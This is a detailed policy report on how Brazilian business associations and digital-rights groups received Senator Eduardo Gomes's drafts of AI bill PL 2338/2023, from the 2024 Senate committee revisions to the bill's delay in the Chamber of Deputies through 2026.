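# How industry and civil society received Senator Eduardo Gomes's report on Brazil's AI bill

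## What did Gomes's report propose, and how did it change before the Senate vote?

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill to regulate artificial intelligence. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in 2023, and the Senate passed a rewritten version on 10 December 2024. Eduardo Gomes, a senator for Tocantins from the right-wing Liberal Party, wrote that version. Business associations said his drafts would burden innovation. Digital-rights groups and some academics said his last changes weakened the text, though several of these groups still wanted it to pass. The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, which had not yet voted on it in late November 2026.

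### Gomes and the committee

The bill began as a draft by a commission of jurists that the Senate set up in March 2022. Pacheco introduced it as PL 2338/2023, and in August 2023 the Senate installed a temporary committee on artificial intelligence, the CTIA, to examine it. The CTIA also examined seven other AI bills, including PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had already passed. Carlos Viana of Podemos chaired the committee, and Gomes was its rapporteur.

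A rapporteur studies a bill for a committee, rules on the amendments and proposes the text that the committee votes on. Gomes proposed a substitute text, a full rewrite of the original, so senators were debating his wording rather than Pacheco's. Senate rules further strengthen the rapporteur's position, because an amendment that the committee does not accept counts as nonexistent once the bill reaches the plenary, and its supporters have to file it again. Gomes's influence still had limits, because party leaders can demand a separate vote on a single amendment, and some of the senators pushing hardest for changes came from his own party.

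Gomes was a slightly surprising author for this bill because he had been the Bolsonaro government's leader in Congress for three years and three months, yet he drafted it with help from ministries of the Lula government. He also worked with Laura Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur of the commission of jurists, and Bruno Bioni, a director of Data Privacy Brasil. He thanked all of them in the plenary session of 10 December, transcribed in Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024).

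### What the text contains

The final text classifies AI systems by the harm their use can do. It prohibits some, including systems meant to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. High-risk systems, the next level down, are subject to extra duties because their use can seriously affect people's rights or safety. Article 14 lists these systems, but regulators can add new cases, and a clause from December 2024 strengthens their duty to give reasons when they do.

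The main extra duty for high-risk systems is the algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of a system's effects on people's rights and of the steps to limit harm. Before that, a developer or user can determine a system's risk class through a preliminary assessment, which was originally mandatory but became a recommended practice. The text also provides for a public database of high-risk systems and for reports of serious security incidents. Some principles, such as human oversight and auditability, apply to every system regardless of risk.

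The text has a chapter on the rights of people affected by AI systems. Gomes trimmed the general rights and limited the more demanding ones, such as the right to an explanation, to high-risk systems. On work, the text only offers guidelines for public policy, for instance on training programmes.

Separate rules apply to generative AI and general-purpose AI (models or systems that can perform many different tasks, such as large language models) when they pose a systemic risk, roughly a risk of harm to society at large. Developers of these systems have to supply technical documentation and clear instructions so that companies building on a model can tell how it works.

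The report also contains a copyright chapter. Humberto Costa, a Workers' Party senator, argued in the plenary that creative work is the main input of AI and that businesses pay for their inputs. Critics objected to the chapter's demands on developers. Eduardo Girão, of the Novo party, said it was impracticable to identify in detail the content used to train a model.

Gomes relied on the SIA for enforcement rather than a single new agency. The SIA is a proposed national system of AI regulation and governance, made up of public regulators and coordinated by the data protection authority (ANPD). Sector regulators would handle AI in their own fields, and the ANPD would cover economic activities that have no regulator. Gomes rejected an amendment to give employers' confederations seats in the SIA because, he said, its job is to coordinate public bodies. He conceded that the ANPD would need investment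 and restructuring to take on the work.

### Eight months of drafts

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 April | Gomes presents a preliminary text |
| 18 June | Gomes presents his report, and committee members take time to study it |
| 4 July | First revision |
| 9 July | Viana postpones the committee vote |
| 28 November | Second revision |
| 3 December | Third revision; the committee vote slips by two days |
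| 5 December | The CTIA approves the text |
| 10 December | The Senate approves the text, with one article reworded |

The July revision incorporated 41 amendments, 21 of them in full, according to the lists in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the bill's official record. The committee was scheduled to vote on 9 July. That day Marcos Rogério, a Liberal Party colleague of Gomes, filed requests to postpone both the debate and the vote, and Viana postponed the matter amid pressure from industry groups against the text. The next version came nearly five months later. In between, the CTIA held one hearing, on 4 September, about self-regulation and good practice. A lawyer for the CNI, the National Confederation of Industry, was among the five speakers.

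When Gomes came back on 28 November he began with the scale of the consultation. Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the transcript of that meeting, has his figures:

- 470 days since the committee's installation, with five extensions of its term
- one preliminary text and four reports
- 149 amendments
- more than 2,000 pages of submissions from society
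- dozens of public hearings

The official record numbers the amendments, so their total is easy to confirm. Gomes is the only source for the page count. Pacheco gave the plenary a more exact count of the hearings on 10 December, while refusing a request for one more debate: 12 by the commission of jurists and 14 by the CTIA, plus a plenary debate on 11 June. "Dozens" is therefore accurate only if the hearings of both bodies are counted.

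The November version loosened the text in several places. It exempted individuals who use AI for private, non-economic purposes, and it exempted research and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real conditions. It also made the preliminary assessment voluntary. Gomes dropped the concept of a designated AI officer within companies to avoid dictating their internal structures. He removed large scale as a criterion for high risk because he accepted that most AI systems train on large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy regulatory burden. Sector regulators gained a larger role in handling incident reports and registering high-risk systems. A few changes tightened the text, such as stronger protection for children.

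Viana then kept the window for amendments open until 2 December. Senators filed 49 more between 28 November and 3 December, about a quarter of all the amendments the committee received. Gomes's figure of 149 therefore excludes these late amendments, and he had only days to rule on them.

Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the transcript of the 5 December meeting, describes what changed after 28 November. Gomes took internet platforms' systems off the high-risk list and cut most uses of information integrity (the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information) as a ground for regulation. He also adjusted the copyright rules and added a clause requiring the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating. Viana later told the plenary that he had suspended a session so Gomes could remove passages that opponents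 read as regulating social networks. Viana gave no date, but his account fits the two-day delay in December.

One more article seems to have been added at the very end. Marcos Rogério had proposed an amendment to guard against readings of the law that would restrict free expression, and it appears in the official list of accepted amendments for 5 December but not in the list for 3 December.

By the time of the vote, after a small correction he made in plenary, Gomes had accepted 28 of the committee's 198 amendments in full and 56 in part, twice the July total. The text changed less than that increase suggests, because earlier versions had already included some of the amendments without acknowledgment, as Gomes explained on 5 December.

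The official record shows the CTIA's approval but does not include a vote count. The committee asked the plenary to treat the bill as urgent. The plenary agreed the same day but set the vote for 10 December to give senators time to study the text.

Senators filed 45 more amendments. One senator withdrew 14 of his own, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The parties had also agreed to drop their demands for separate votes on copyright, the protection of children, and the powers of the regulators. That left a constitutional objection from Esperidião Amin, of the Progressistas party, who argued that only the president of Brazil can initiate the creation of a government body. Gomes gave way and changed Article 44, which had directly established the SIA, the bill's enforcement system. Under the new wording, the executive "is authorised to establish" it. In practice, this leaves the creation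 of the system to the government, although the Senate treated the change as a matter of wording.

Amin also asked for the text to name uses that should not count as high-risk, and Gomes answered that he would work the suggestions in. The official record contains no sign that he did. Before the vote, the presiding senator, Weverton, read out only the change to Article 44, and no other change appears in the record. The final text is thus the committee's text of 5 December with Article 44 reworded.

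The Senate approved the text by symbolic vote, in which the chair asks those in favour to remain as they are and nobody counts them. Weverton named Cleitinho, Girão and Hamilton Mourão as voting against, and the official record adds Magno Malta. Because the parties had struck a deal beforehand, the short list of opponents is weak evidence of how many senators liked the text.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

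Gomes told the plenary that the Chamber could improve the bill and that the Senate would be discussing it again in the first half of 2025, but the Senate did not send the bill to the Chamber until 17 March 2025.

More than a year later, the Chamber's own rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote in June 2026, saying progress depended on prior talks with the Senate. By mid-July the vote had slipped until after that year's elections, and Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described the delay as a regulatory vacuum for companies.

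On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 23 November the columnist Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, wrote that it was stalled and blamed a group of deputies close to the large technology companies. He wrote that the companies' strategy is to delay the vote for as long as possible, then remove the substance from the text and leave the contested subjects to later regulation. He added that the same deputies had kept a competition bill for digital markets off the agenda. That bill appears to have been approved since, as Motta welcomes its approval in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*.

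## Why did industry groups say the report would hold back innovation?

Most of the business associations that criticised Gomes's drafts accepted that Brazil would have an AI law. They objected that the drafts covered far too many systems and repeated rules companies already have to follow.

On 3 May 2024, nine days after the preliminary text appeared, 24 entities sent the CTIA a joint letter, ABES's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024). ABES is the software companies' association. The signatories ranged from startups and payment firms to shopping centres and private universities, and many belonged to a business forum on data protection. They welcomed the role of sector regulators, the provisions on self-regulation and the sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. But they wanted the Senate to reconsider the central authority, civil liability, the new rights,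 the sanctions and the governance duties.

Industry groups usually argued that Brazilian law already addressed these issues. The data protection law and the consumer code already provide penalties, and the groups said new ones would punish the same conduct twice. The draft's liability rules required no proof of fault for high-risk systems and presumed fault for all others, which the signatories thought would discourage investment. They also worried that the new rights would apply to any product with an AI component. Since nearly every Brazilian company would soon have such a product, they predicted mass lawsuits on an unprecedented scale. Gomes later limited the more demanding rights to high-risk systems. By December, ABES no longer listed liability or sanctions among its main examples of problems.

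### Duties beyond high-risk systems

The preliminary assessment was the easiest requirement to criticize, because the early drafts applied it to every AI system. Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the startup Talisman, told senators on 1 July that even a model that separates cats from dogs would need one (Senado Federal, *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). At the 4 September hearing, the lawyer Luis Fernando Prado said that developers and users would both have to document the assessment and keep it for five years. He said companies would need a department just for this, since most software will soon contain some AI (Senado Federal, *22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024).

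The CNI's lawyer, Christina Aires, spoke for manufacturers at the same hearing. She saw no reason to impose governance duties on the many factory systems that only exchange data with other machines and handle no personal data. She asked the Senate to regulate only high-risk systems, and only once they reach the market. Otherwise, she said, programmers would have to work with a regulator beside them.

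The November draft largely addressed the objections to the assessment and to rules that applied before market entry. ABES still wanted a law that applied only to prohibited systems, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Granting this request would have changed less by then, because the heaviest duties already applied only to those groups.

### Technology or use?

ABES also argued that the bill regulated the technology rather than its use. In its statement of 2 December (ABES, 2024), it compared this to restricting research on a harmful chemical without considering its medical uses. It asked the Senate to replace "high-risk systems" with "high-risk uses" throughout the section.

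I think the general complaint is overstated, because Article 14 already defined high risk by a system's purposes and contexts of use, and ABES's proposed wording kept that phrase. Specific entries were more open to the criticism. Felipe França of Conselho Digital, which represents internet applications, said the entry on biometric emotion recognition could also cover an ordinary filter on a social network.

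Gomes himself sometimes based his reasoning on how a system is used. Some amendments would have kept a company's role under the law the same when only the system's purpose changed. He rejected them because a new purpose can by itself change the risk.

### Generative AI and the open list

ABES said that Articles 29 and 30 treated all generative AI as potentially high-risk, whatever its application, and wanted their duties to apply only to high-risk applications. It also found the definition of systemic risk too broad and suggested a threshold based on computing power, such as the 10^26 operations in a 2023 US executive order. Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade group, said in September that a model's provider cannot foresee everything its customers will do with it.

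The dispute over the high-risk list was about who could extend it. Article 15 sets the criteria regulators must use to add new entries. Costa-Ribeiro objected that one criterion, the number of people affected, could make any successful product high-risk. Patricia Peck, a lawyer who spoke at the same hearing, warned that reclassification could disrupt investments that take years to pay off. Aires wanted exhaustive lists so that companies would know their duties in advance.

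ABES was less consistent on this. It signed the May letter, which described more dynamic parameters for high-risk systems as an advance. In December it asked the Senate to delete Article 15, mainly to keep regulators away from social media feeds, but the same statement also proposed new wording for the article.

### Too little time

The preliminary text had grown from about 40 articles to 70, and the committee hoped to vote within weeks so that the president could sign the law during the G20 summit in November. The 24 entities called for a longer consultation and got one, though not only because of their arguments. Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that Viana postponed the July vote to allow deeper discussion. The news site Brasil de Fato instead blamed resistance from the right and lobbying by technology companies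 and the CNI.

ABES complained again in December, when the committee scheduled a vote three working days after Gomes presented a heavily revised text. ABES also rejected the idea that the Chamber could fix any defects later. Gomes then gave the government and opposition 48 hours to respond on two disputed points, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*. That was very little time for such a long law, although most of its structure had been public since the summer.

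### Copyright

Developers train models by copying and analysing large amounts of text, images and sound, a process known as text and data mining. ABES attacked three rules in the November draft:

- Article 62 required developers to identify each piece of content used in training.
- Article 63 did not allow mining for commercial purposes.
- Articles 64 and 65 provided for payment to rights holders, which ABES said would apply retroactively.

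It said that these rules would make Brazilian data too expensive to use and might force companies to "untrain" existing models. Startups in finance, health and farming would also suffer, because they build on other companies' models. Data centres would lose business, despite an exemption for storage and transport infrastructure.

The next day, 22 associations made a similar case in Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024). Brasscom represents information and communication technology companies, but nine of the signatories came from agribusiness, including the national association of garlic growers. The associations argued that developers would train fewer models on Brazilian Portuguese, which would leave farmers and researchers with worse tools. They asked the committee to discuss copyright separately or, failing that, to legalise training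 on copyrighted works unless the rights holder opts out.

An amendment by Senator Mecias de Jesus took up many of these objections. He wanted to delete Article 65 and let rights holders block the use of their works under Article 62. He cited the cost and also said that Brazil has no consolidated public database of who owns which rights, so a developer may not know whom to pay.

This objection seems stronger than ABES's claim about cost, for which ABES gave no estimate. In July, Rodrigo Scotti of ABRIA, the Brazilian AI association, said that a model needs Machado de Assis's *Memórias Póstumas de Brás Cubas* to learn about Brazilian literature. The example is weak because Machado died in 1908 and the novel is in the public domain, so developers would not have to pay to use its text.

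Creators wanted the chapter because they feared that developers would take their work and then compete with them. In April 2024, a group of creative-sector and legal bodies wrote to senators asking for provisions to protect artists, academics and journalists (Pro-Música Brasil, 2024). Paulo Rosa, president of Pro-Música, which represents record producers, said that creators welcome AI that helps human artists but reject tools that replace people with machines (Pro-Música Brasil, *Mercado fonográfico defende a criatividade humana*, 2024). The same source reports that Gomes received the group's suggestions.

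By December the campaign had famous supporters. At the committee meeting of 5 December, Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, presented a letter backing Gomes's report. According to Senado Federal, the names he read out included Milton Nascimento, Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres. After the plenary vote, an interviewee in Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) said that many digital artists were losing work to systems that use human work. She considered the text a minimum and wanted the Chamber to add to it.

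The same arguments continued in the Chamber of Deputies. In September 2025, the Culture Ministry responded to the warning that training would move abroad. In slides published by the Chamber, it argued that foreign companies must respect Brazilian law if they want to sell in Brazil, wherever they train their models. That would reduce the advantage of moving if Brazil can enforce the rule against a company whose training data it cannot inspect.

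Article 63 lets research bodies, museums, archives and libraries use protected works without permission. Another presentation to the Câmara dos Deputados called this too broad and incompatible with the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which allows exceptions only in certain special cases. Instituto Millenium, a pro-market think tank, instead wanted to extend the exception to companies. In its slides for the Câmara, it also proposed that developers name only the database they used, to protect startups' methods.

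### What ABES asked for and what Gomes granted

Gomes ruled on senators' amendments, not on ABES's statement, but several amendments covered the same points. The table matches them by subject.

| ABES's request, 2 December | Gomes's ruling, 5 December | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move copyright to another bill, or drop identification and payment and allow commercial mining | Partly granted: he adjusted the rules and kept the chapter | To balance the sectors' interests without unduly restricting authors' rights |
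| Limit generative AI duties to high-risk applications | Refused | The text already limited the duties to systems with systemic risk |
| Take internet platforms' systems off the high-risk list | Granted | The entry was too generic and could affect free expression |
| Delete Article 15, on new high-risk categories | Refused, with a stronger duty on regulators to give reasons | The list has to keep up with new uses |
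| Remove information integrity and related terms from Articles 31 and 42 | Granted for Article 31, refused for Article 42 | Free expression; Article 42 deals with reports of serious incidents |
| Replace "high-risk systems" with "high-risk uses" | No separate ruling | None |

ABES got most of what it wanted on platforms but much less on copyright. The bill that went to the Chamber kept the copyright rules on identification, limits on commercial data mining, and payment.

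Gomes gave industry a second reason for keeping the high-risk list open. If the list were closed, a company whose risky use was missing from it would escape duties that its competitors had to meet. He thought this could distort competition and harm Brazilian industry itself. But he accepted that regulators had too much discretion.

Gomes refused to give employers' confederations seats in the SIA. He also turned down a proposal for free-trade zones for AI data centres, because duty-free imports could hurt Brazilian equipment makers. He rejected further cuts to the impact assessment, saying he had already loosened the rules considerably.

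### A divided industry

The critics disagreed about how to change the bill. At the July hearing, Marcelo Almeida of ABES called the preliminary assessment censorship and proposed a new text based on the Chamber's older bill, PL 21/2020, and a substitute by Senator Marcos Pontes. Ana Bialer, a consultant for the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, treated the risk-based structure as already decided by the Senate and asked for specific changes.

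Other businesses supported Gomes. On 5 December he thanked broadcasters, the bank federation Febraban, the health confederation CNSaúde and the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp. Record producers had their own commercial reasons to defend the copyright chapter.

The CNI's position was less clear. Its representative Jefferson de Oliveira Gomes testified on 1 July that Brazil was "by far" the most restrictive of 37 countries, without giving criteria for the ranking. In September, Aires called risk-based regulation logical and proportionate and concentrated on the amendments the CNI wanted. Brasil de Fato still named the CNI among the bill's opponents in early December, alongside Google and Meta, but the CNI did not sign the copyright note of 3 December. Two days later, Senator Gomes said that it had signalled convergence with his text.

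If so, the convergence did not last. The CNI's August 2025 slides, in Câmara dos Deputados' *Considerações competitividade e ecossistema PL 2.338/2023* (2025), list eight criticisms of the bill. Several are familiar, including vague definitions of high risk, restrictions on training and overlapping regulators. The CNI also objected to principles such as precaution, which it considered wrongly borrowed from environmental law. Its first criticism was that the bill regulates systems from their conception, although the Senate had by then exempted most research and development done before systems reach the market.

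The CNI moved from broad condemnation to negotiating details, and after the Senate vote it sought to renegotiate much of what had been agreed. It also asked for preference for systems developed in Brazil, which would do little for the foreign companies that had opposed the bill alongside it.

### Was the bill stricter than the EU AI Act?

ABES said that the November draft was more prescriptive and restrictive than the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. In July, Scotti had cited ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, as saying that the Brazilian text contained 69 obligations, compared with 39 in the European one. These totals give little indication of how burdensome each obligation is, and they predate the later revisions.

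Prado's comparison with European law in September was more useful because he named provisions. He said that Brazil had no equivalent of the European exemptions for testing before market entry and for open-source systems, and that European law did not expressly require a documented preliminary assessment of every system. The November draft addressed his objection about the assessment and much of his objection about testing.

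Bialer had found no structured exceptions for high-risk uses in Gomes's June report, whereas the European law exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The next revision seems to have narrowed this gap, since Lang noted in September that Article 14 now excluded systems that are not decisive for the outcome. Bialer also described the European high-risk list as exhaustive, which is true at any given time, although the European Commission can add uses to it.

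The claim is strongest on copyright. European law allows commercial text and data mining unless the rights holder opts out, and the Brazilian chapter is much less permissive. But Europe is stricter on fines. Costa-Ribeiro objected to penalties of R$50 million or 2% of revenue, while the European maximum is 7% of worldwide turnover. ABES also proposed a threshold for systemic risk ten times higher than the European one, taken from a US order that lasted only until January 2025.

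The claim that the report would hold back innovation was plausible for the July text but too sweeping by December. ABES's evidence of harm in Europe was even weaker, because its figure, that 60% of European companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, is about regulation in general.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the European AI law's main high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026, and easing some burdens on smaller companies. Such changes make the Brazilian bill look stricter by comparison if it is not amended.

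Ronaldo Lemos, a lawyer and the director of ITS Rio, doubted that Europe was the right model. At the September hearing he quoted Gabriele Mazzini, who helped write the European law, as advising others not to copy it. Lemos compared the bill to a football team made up entirely of defenders, arguing that Brazil had imported Europe's rules on risk without the investment policies that accompany them there. The national AI plan promoted AI in health, for example, while the bill treated much of it as high-risk.

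Lemos shared industry's worry about innovation, but to address it he wanted the bill to also cover worker training, economic concentration, clean energy for data centres and joint international purchasing of technology. He also criticised the Senate for not publishing the responses to its consultation until someone filed a freedom-of-information request.

### Industry's position since the Senate vote

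The 2025 legislative agenda coordinated by the CNI included AI among its priorities, according to Congresso em Foco's *Setor industrial apresenta prioridades ao Congresso na agenda de 2025*. By August, the CNI was asking the Chamber to regulate only high-risk and prohibited uses and to reduce requirements such as the impact assessment. It accepted a central authority on the condition that this body only coordinate and leave technical rules and inspections to sector regulators. In May 2024, the business forum had similarly asked for the SIA to be a collegiate body in which no agency outranks another.

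The government reopened the question of the SIA on 8 December 2025, when it sent Congress a separate bill to establish the system (IAB, *Indicação nº 121/2025*, 2025), so businesses had two texts to follow. In May 2026, an article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) noted that supporters of the AI bill promise legal certainty, but warned that the bill could instead undermine predictability if the Chamber leaves it unchanged.

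## Why did civil-society groups and academics say the final text was weakened?

Digital-rights and consumer groups thought Gomes's bill was too weak from the start, so his last changes explain only part of their criticism. When they said he had weakened the text, they were mostly comparing it with the July 2024 version, which had met some of their early demands.

### What they asked for in May 2024

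On 9 May 2024 Gomes received comments on his preliminary text from Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, 2024), a coalition of more than 50 civil-society and academic organisations. The co-signatories included a campaign against police facial recognition and a national institute of criminal law.

CDR and its allies asked for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public spaces. They also wanted the law itself to list high-risk systems. Pacheco's original bill listed uses such as hiring, credit rating and medical diagnosis, but Gomes's preliminary text only gave regulators criteria for drawing up a list later. The groups saw this as an attempt to suspend duties that companies considered expensive, and argued that people's protection at school and at work should not depend on future agreements.

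A day earlier, the consumer association Idec had called for the draft's strict liability for high-risk systems to cover every AI system and every company in the supply chain. Idec (2024) argued that presuming fault for other systems was not enough, because consumers and even courts struggle to trace a defect inside an opaque system. It added that the consumer code already imposes strict liability on sellers, and the Constitution imposes it on public bodies. Business associations criticized the same article for the opposite reason.

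Idec also wanted regulators to treat credit scoring as high-risk. It cited research on Serasa Experian, one of Brazil's main credit bureaus, whose scores used the first three digits of a person's postcode. Those digits had an 83% correlation with where non-white people live, so seemingly neutral data could bring race into lending decisions.

Some of these demands succeeded. By July the text had a high-risk list again. Idec had also asked Gomes to delete an exemption for systems based on open formats. Gomes appears to have dropped it, since the business lawyer Luis Fernando Prado complained in September that the bill had no open-source exemption.

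### The preliminary assessment

Article 12 of the July text required companies to assess a system's level of risk before putting it on the market. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) presented this as one of the bill's protections in its campaign leaflet *A Inteligência Artificial já está afetando a todos* (2024).

In November Gomes made the assessment a voluntary good practice, with incentives for companies that carry it out. According to Senado Federal, he said the change would encourage companies to manage risks actively instead of merely complying with a rule. A week later he rejected requests to loosen the assessments further, saying he had already made them much more flexible out of respect for economic freedom.

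André Fernandes, who directs a law and technology research institute in Recife that belongs to CDR, told Brasil de Fato that good practices matter but that too many rules had moved into that category. He called the remaining controls "partially sufficient".

The change matters because the heavier duties depend on a system's risk class. A high-risk system still needs an algorithmic impact assessment, but a company that skips the first check may never establish that its system is high-risk. The system would then have to come to regulators' attention, and be added to the public database, some other way.

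The text was also inconsistent about the preliminary assessment. Senator Mecias de Jesus pointed out that Article 12 made it optional while Article 25 required companies to submit it with the impact assessment, and he wanted it to be optional throughout. Gomes rejected four amendments on the two assessments, so the requirement in Article 25 seems to have survived. If so, developers of acknowledged high-risk systems still have to do the preliminary assessment, and it is optional only for systems whose risk nobody has checked.

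### Research, testing and simplified rules

Until November the bill also covered systems still in development. Gomes said he exempted most research and testing so that people and companies could experiment without an excessive regulatory burden. He also provided for simpler rules for some projects, including those that serve the public interest, industrial policy or scientific policy.

Jonas Valente of the Oxford Internet Institute and Helena Martins of the Federal University of Ceará criticised these changes in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato. They argued that a law with advanced safeguards can still achieve little if it applies them to only a few systems. They also said, without naming a source, that the federal government had discreetly supported the bill but began to push for a weaker text once economic and industry ministries joined the talks. Both belong to Diracom, a group that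 campaigns on communication rights, so theirs is not a detached academic assessment.

Their concern about the simplified rules is more convincing than their concern about the research exemption. The law still covers tests in real conditions, where a system is most likely to harm someone before launch. But "projects of public interest" could describe many systems in health, education or policing. How much protection people lose will depend on how regulators write the simplified rules.

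Valente and Martins did credit Gomes with keeping the high-risk list open. They had feared that industry pressure would lead him to close it, which would leave the law out of date almost as soon as it passed.

Data Privacy Brasil, a research and training organisation that belongs to CDR, warned in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) that industry wanted further exemptions, which would free many stages of development and prototyping from the impact assessment. Two days later Gomes rejected an amendment to extend the exemptions, saying that the research exemption was already broad.

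### Protection for workers

Gomes's critics had a strong case on labour, because the November text removed most of the article on workers. Renan Kalil, a federal labour prosecutor, told a hearing on 3 December that Article 56 of the earlier text had contained a series of protections, but that its replacement, Article 58, had only three items (Senado Federal, *51ª Reunião da Comissão de Direitos Humanos e Legislação Participativa*, 2024). One of the lost protections was human review of automated decisions that affect workers.

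Kalil gave the example of drivers and couriers who work through apps. Companies suspend or block them without a clear explanation, and workers often have to go to court to find out why. He also wanted the law to encourage collective bargaining. He cited research on German manufacturing in the 1990s, where companies retrained workers whose tasks were taken over by robots, especially in workplaces with more union members.

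CDR's leaflet had also cited Article 56's rules for limiting mass job losses. According to Valente and Martins, Gomes removed these rules too, and the CNI had lobbied against the worker protections. Data Privacy Brasil called the result a setback for the constitutional right to protection from automation.

Gomes kept only guidelines for public policy. According to the Senado Federal, he rejected three amendments on workers on 5 December because he thought the text already offered minimum guarantees and the debate should mature in the executive branch. The week before, he had said that these provisions would be a basis for later laws. Neither answer explains why human review was unsuitable for this bill.

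Senator Humberto Costa supported the report but still wanted the review. He warned that a company could set a hiring algorithm to accept only white applicants, and that rejected candidates would never learn the reason.

The general rights in Article 6 may partly make up for the loss. In the July text, they allowed people to contest an automated decision and ask for a review, but Gomes later limited the article to high-risk systems. According to CDR's leaflet, the high-risk list included systems that affect working conditions and access to jobs. Workers may therefore still be able to ask for a review, but only if the system counts as high-risk, and its developer no longer has to check that in advance.

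### Facial recognition by police

The exceptions for police were in the bill long before the last drafts. Article 14 of the April text prohibited live biometric identification in public spaces, then allowed it for four purposes:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation
- searches for victims of crime, missing people and people in serious danger
- crimes in progress with a maximum sentence of more than two years
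- recapturing fugitives and carrying out court orders, such as arrest warrants

Idec said these exceptions were almost the rule. CDR and its allies noted that Pacheco's original bill had been stricter, since it required a federal law to authorise such use and had fewer exceptions.

The groups mainly argued that restricting the purposes of facial recognition does little to limit surveillance, because a camera looking for one fugitive has to scan everyone who walks past. They also cited studies showing that the technology makes more errors with Black people, especially Black women, and the case of a football fan whom police wrongly led out of a stadium in Sergipe. The authorities there later stopped using the system. The groups also said that the money Bahia spent on facial recognition could have bought 1,500 ambulances.

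Not everyone in CDR argued for a total ban in the same terms. Fernandes told Brasil de Fato that police should use the technology only with a judge's authorisation and a legal basis, a position close to the first exception. He also strongly opposed using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

By July the rule had moved to Article 13, item IV, but the exceptions stayed. Gomes did not explain them when he presented his last two versions to the committee. Brasil de Fato reported after the Senate vote that the text still allowed live facial recognition in specific situations. Gomes disappointed the groups here by leaving the exceptions unchanged, so their disappointment is weak evidence that his last changes weakened the bill.

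### How recommendation algorithms left the high-risk list

The clearest late deletion was the high-risk listing for algorithms that online platforms use to choose what people see. The November text had applied it to those designed to hold users' attention. Data Privacy Brasil, which cited the entry as Article 14, item VIII, defended it on 3 December because recommendation systems can harm people. The listing would have imposed duties such as an impact assessment without banning the algorithms.

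On 5 December Gomes removed the entry, calling it too generic and a risk to free expression. ABES had asked him to delete it a day earlier, and three senators had proposed amendments to do so.

Gomes rejected three narrower alternatives. Two amendments would have kept the entry or reworded it, and a third would have covered only large-scale content systems that minors can access or that affect their rights. He rejected the third on the grounds that the bill already prohibited systems for producing child sexual abuse material, but that prohibition does not address algorithms that keep recommending harmful videos to children.

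Gomes also deleted two passages on information integrity, which Brasil de Fato quoted in its report on the committee's deal. One was a criterion in Article 15 that would have let regulators add systems to the high-risk list because of risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. He justified removing this safeguard as a way to protect free expression.

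The other was Article 31, on generative AI. It required developers to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before selling a system. Those risks included harm to fundamental rights, the environment and information integrity. Gomes objected only to the link the article made between AI and information, but he deleted the whole article.

Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, defended the deletions, asking who would have the power to decide which information is reliable, precise or consistent. He argued that such vague terms invited a "ministry of truth" and said the government had already created something like one to judge disinformation.

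Costa replied that the bill dealt with the companies that make AI systems, not with who spreads false news, and that a person who asks a system for an article should be able to trust the information in it. This answers part of Rogério's objection, since developers can test for accuracy without policing users' opinions. But it does not settle who would judge accuracy on a disputed political question.

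Fernandes thought the deletions diluted the text but might have little effect, because information integrity remained one of the bill's foundations. Randolfe Rodrigues also said the principle was intact. The surviving wording partly supports them, because the phrase Rogério read out when he attacked the concept on 5 December was almost word for word the one Gomes had kept in the foundations.

However, a foundation only guides how people interpret the law. Article 31 imposed duties on developers, and the Article 15 criterion gave regulators a reason to act. Fernandes's point also does not apply to the platforms, because Gomes accepted another of Rogério's amendments as Article 77. Rogério (2024) proposed that only a specific law could regulate online content where free expression is at stake, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it. Regulators can add other systems to the high-risk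 list, but Article 77 makes it very hard for them to put recommendation algorithms back.

Rodrigues told the committee that he wanted the plenary to debate the deletions and Article 77 again. The Senate left both as they were.

### Critics who wanted the bill to pass

These groups criticised the text without opposing the bill. In July 2024 CDR published an open letter calling on Congress to pass it and to ban police use of facial recognition, as Biometric Update reported in *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge*. The leaflet later that year called on Congress to advance the bill "já" ("now").

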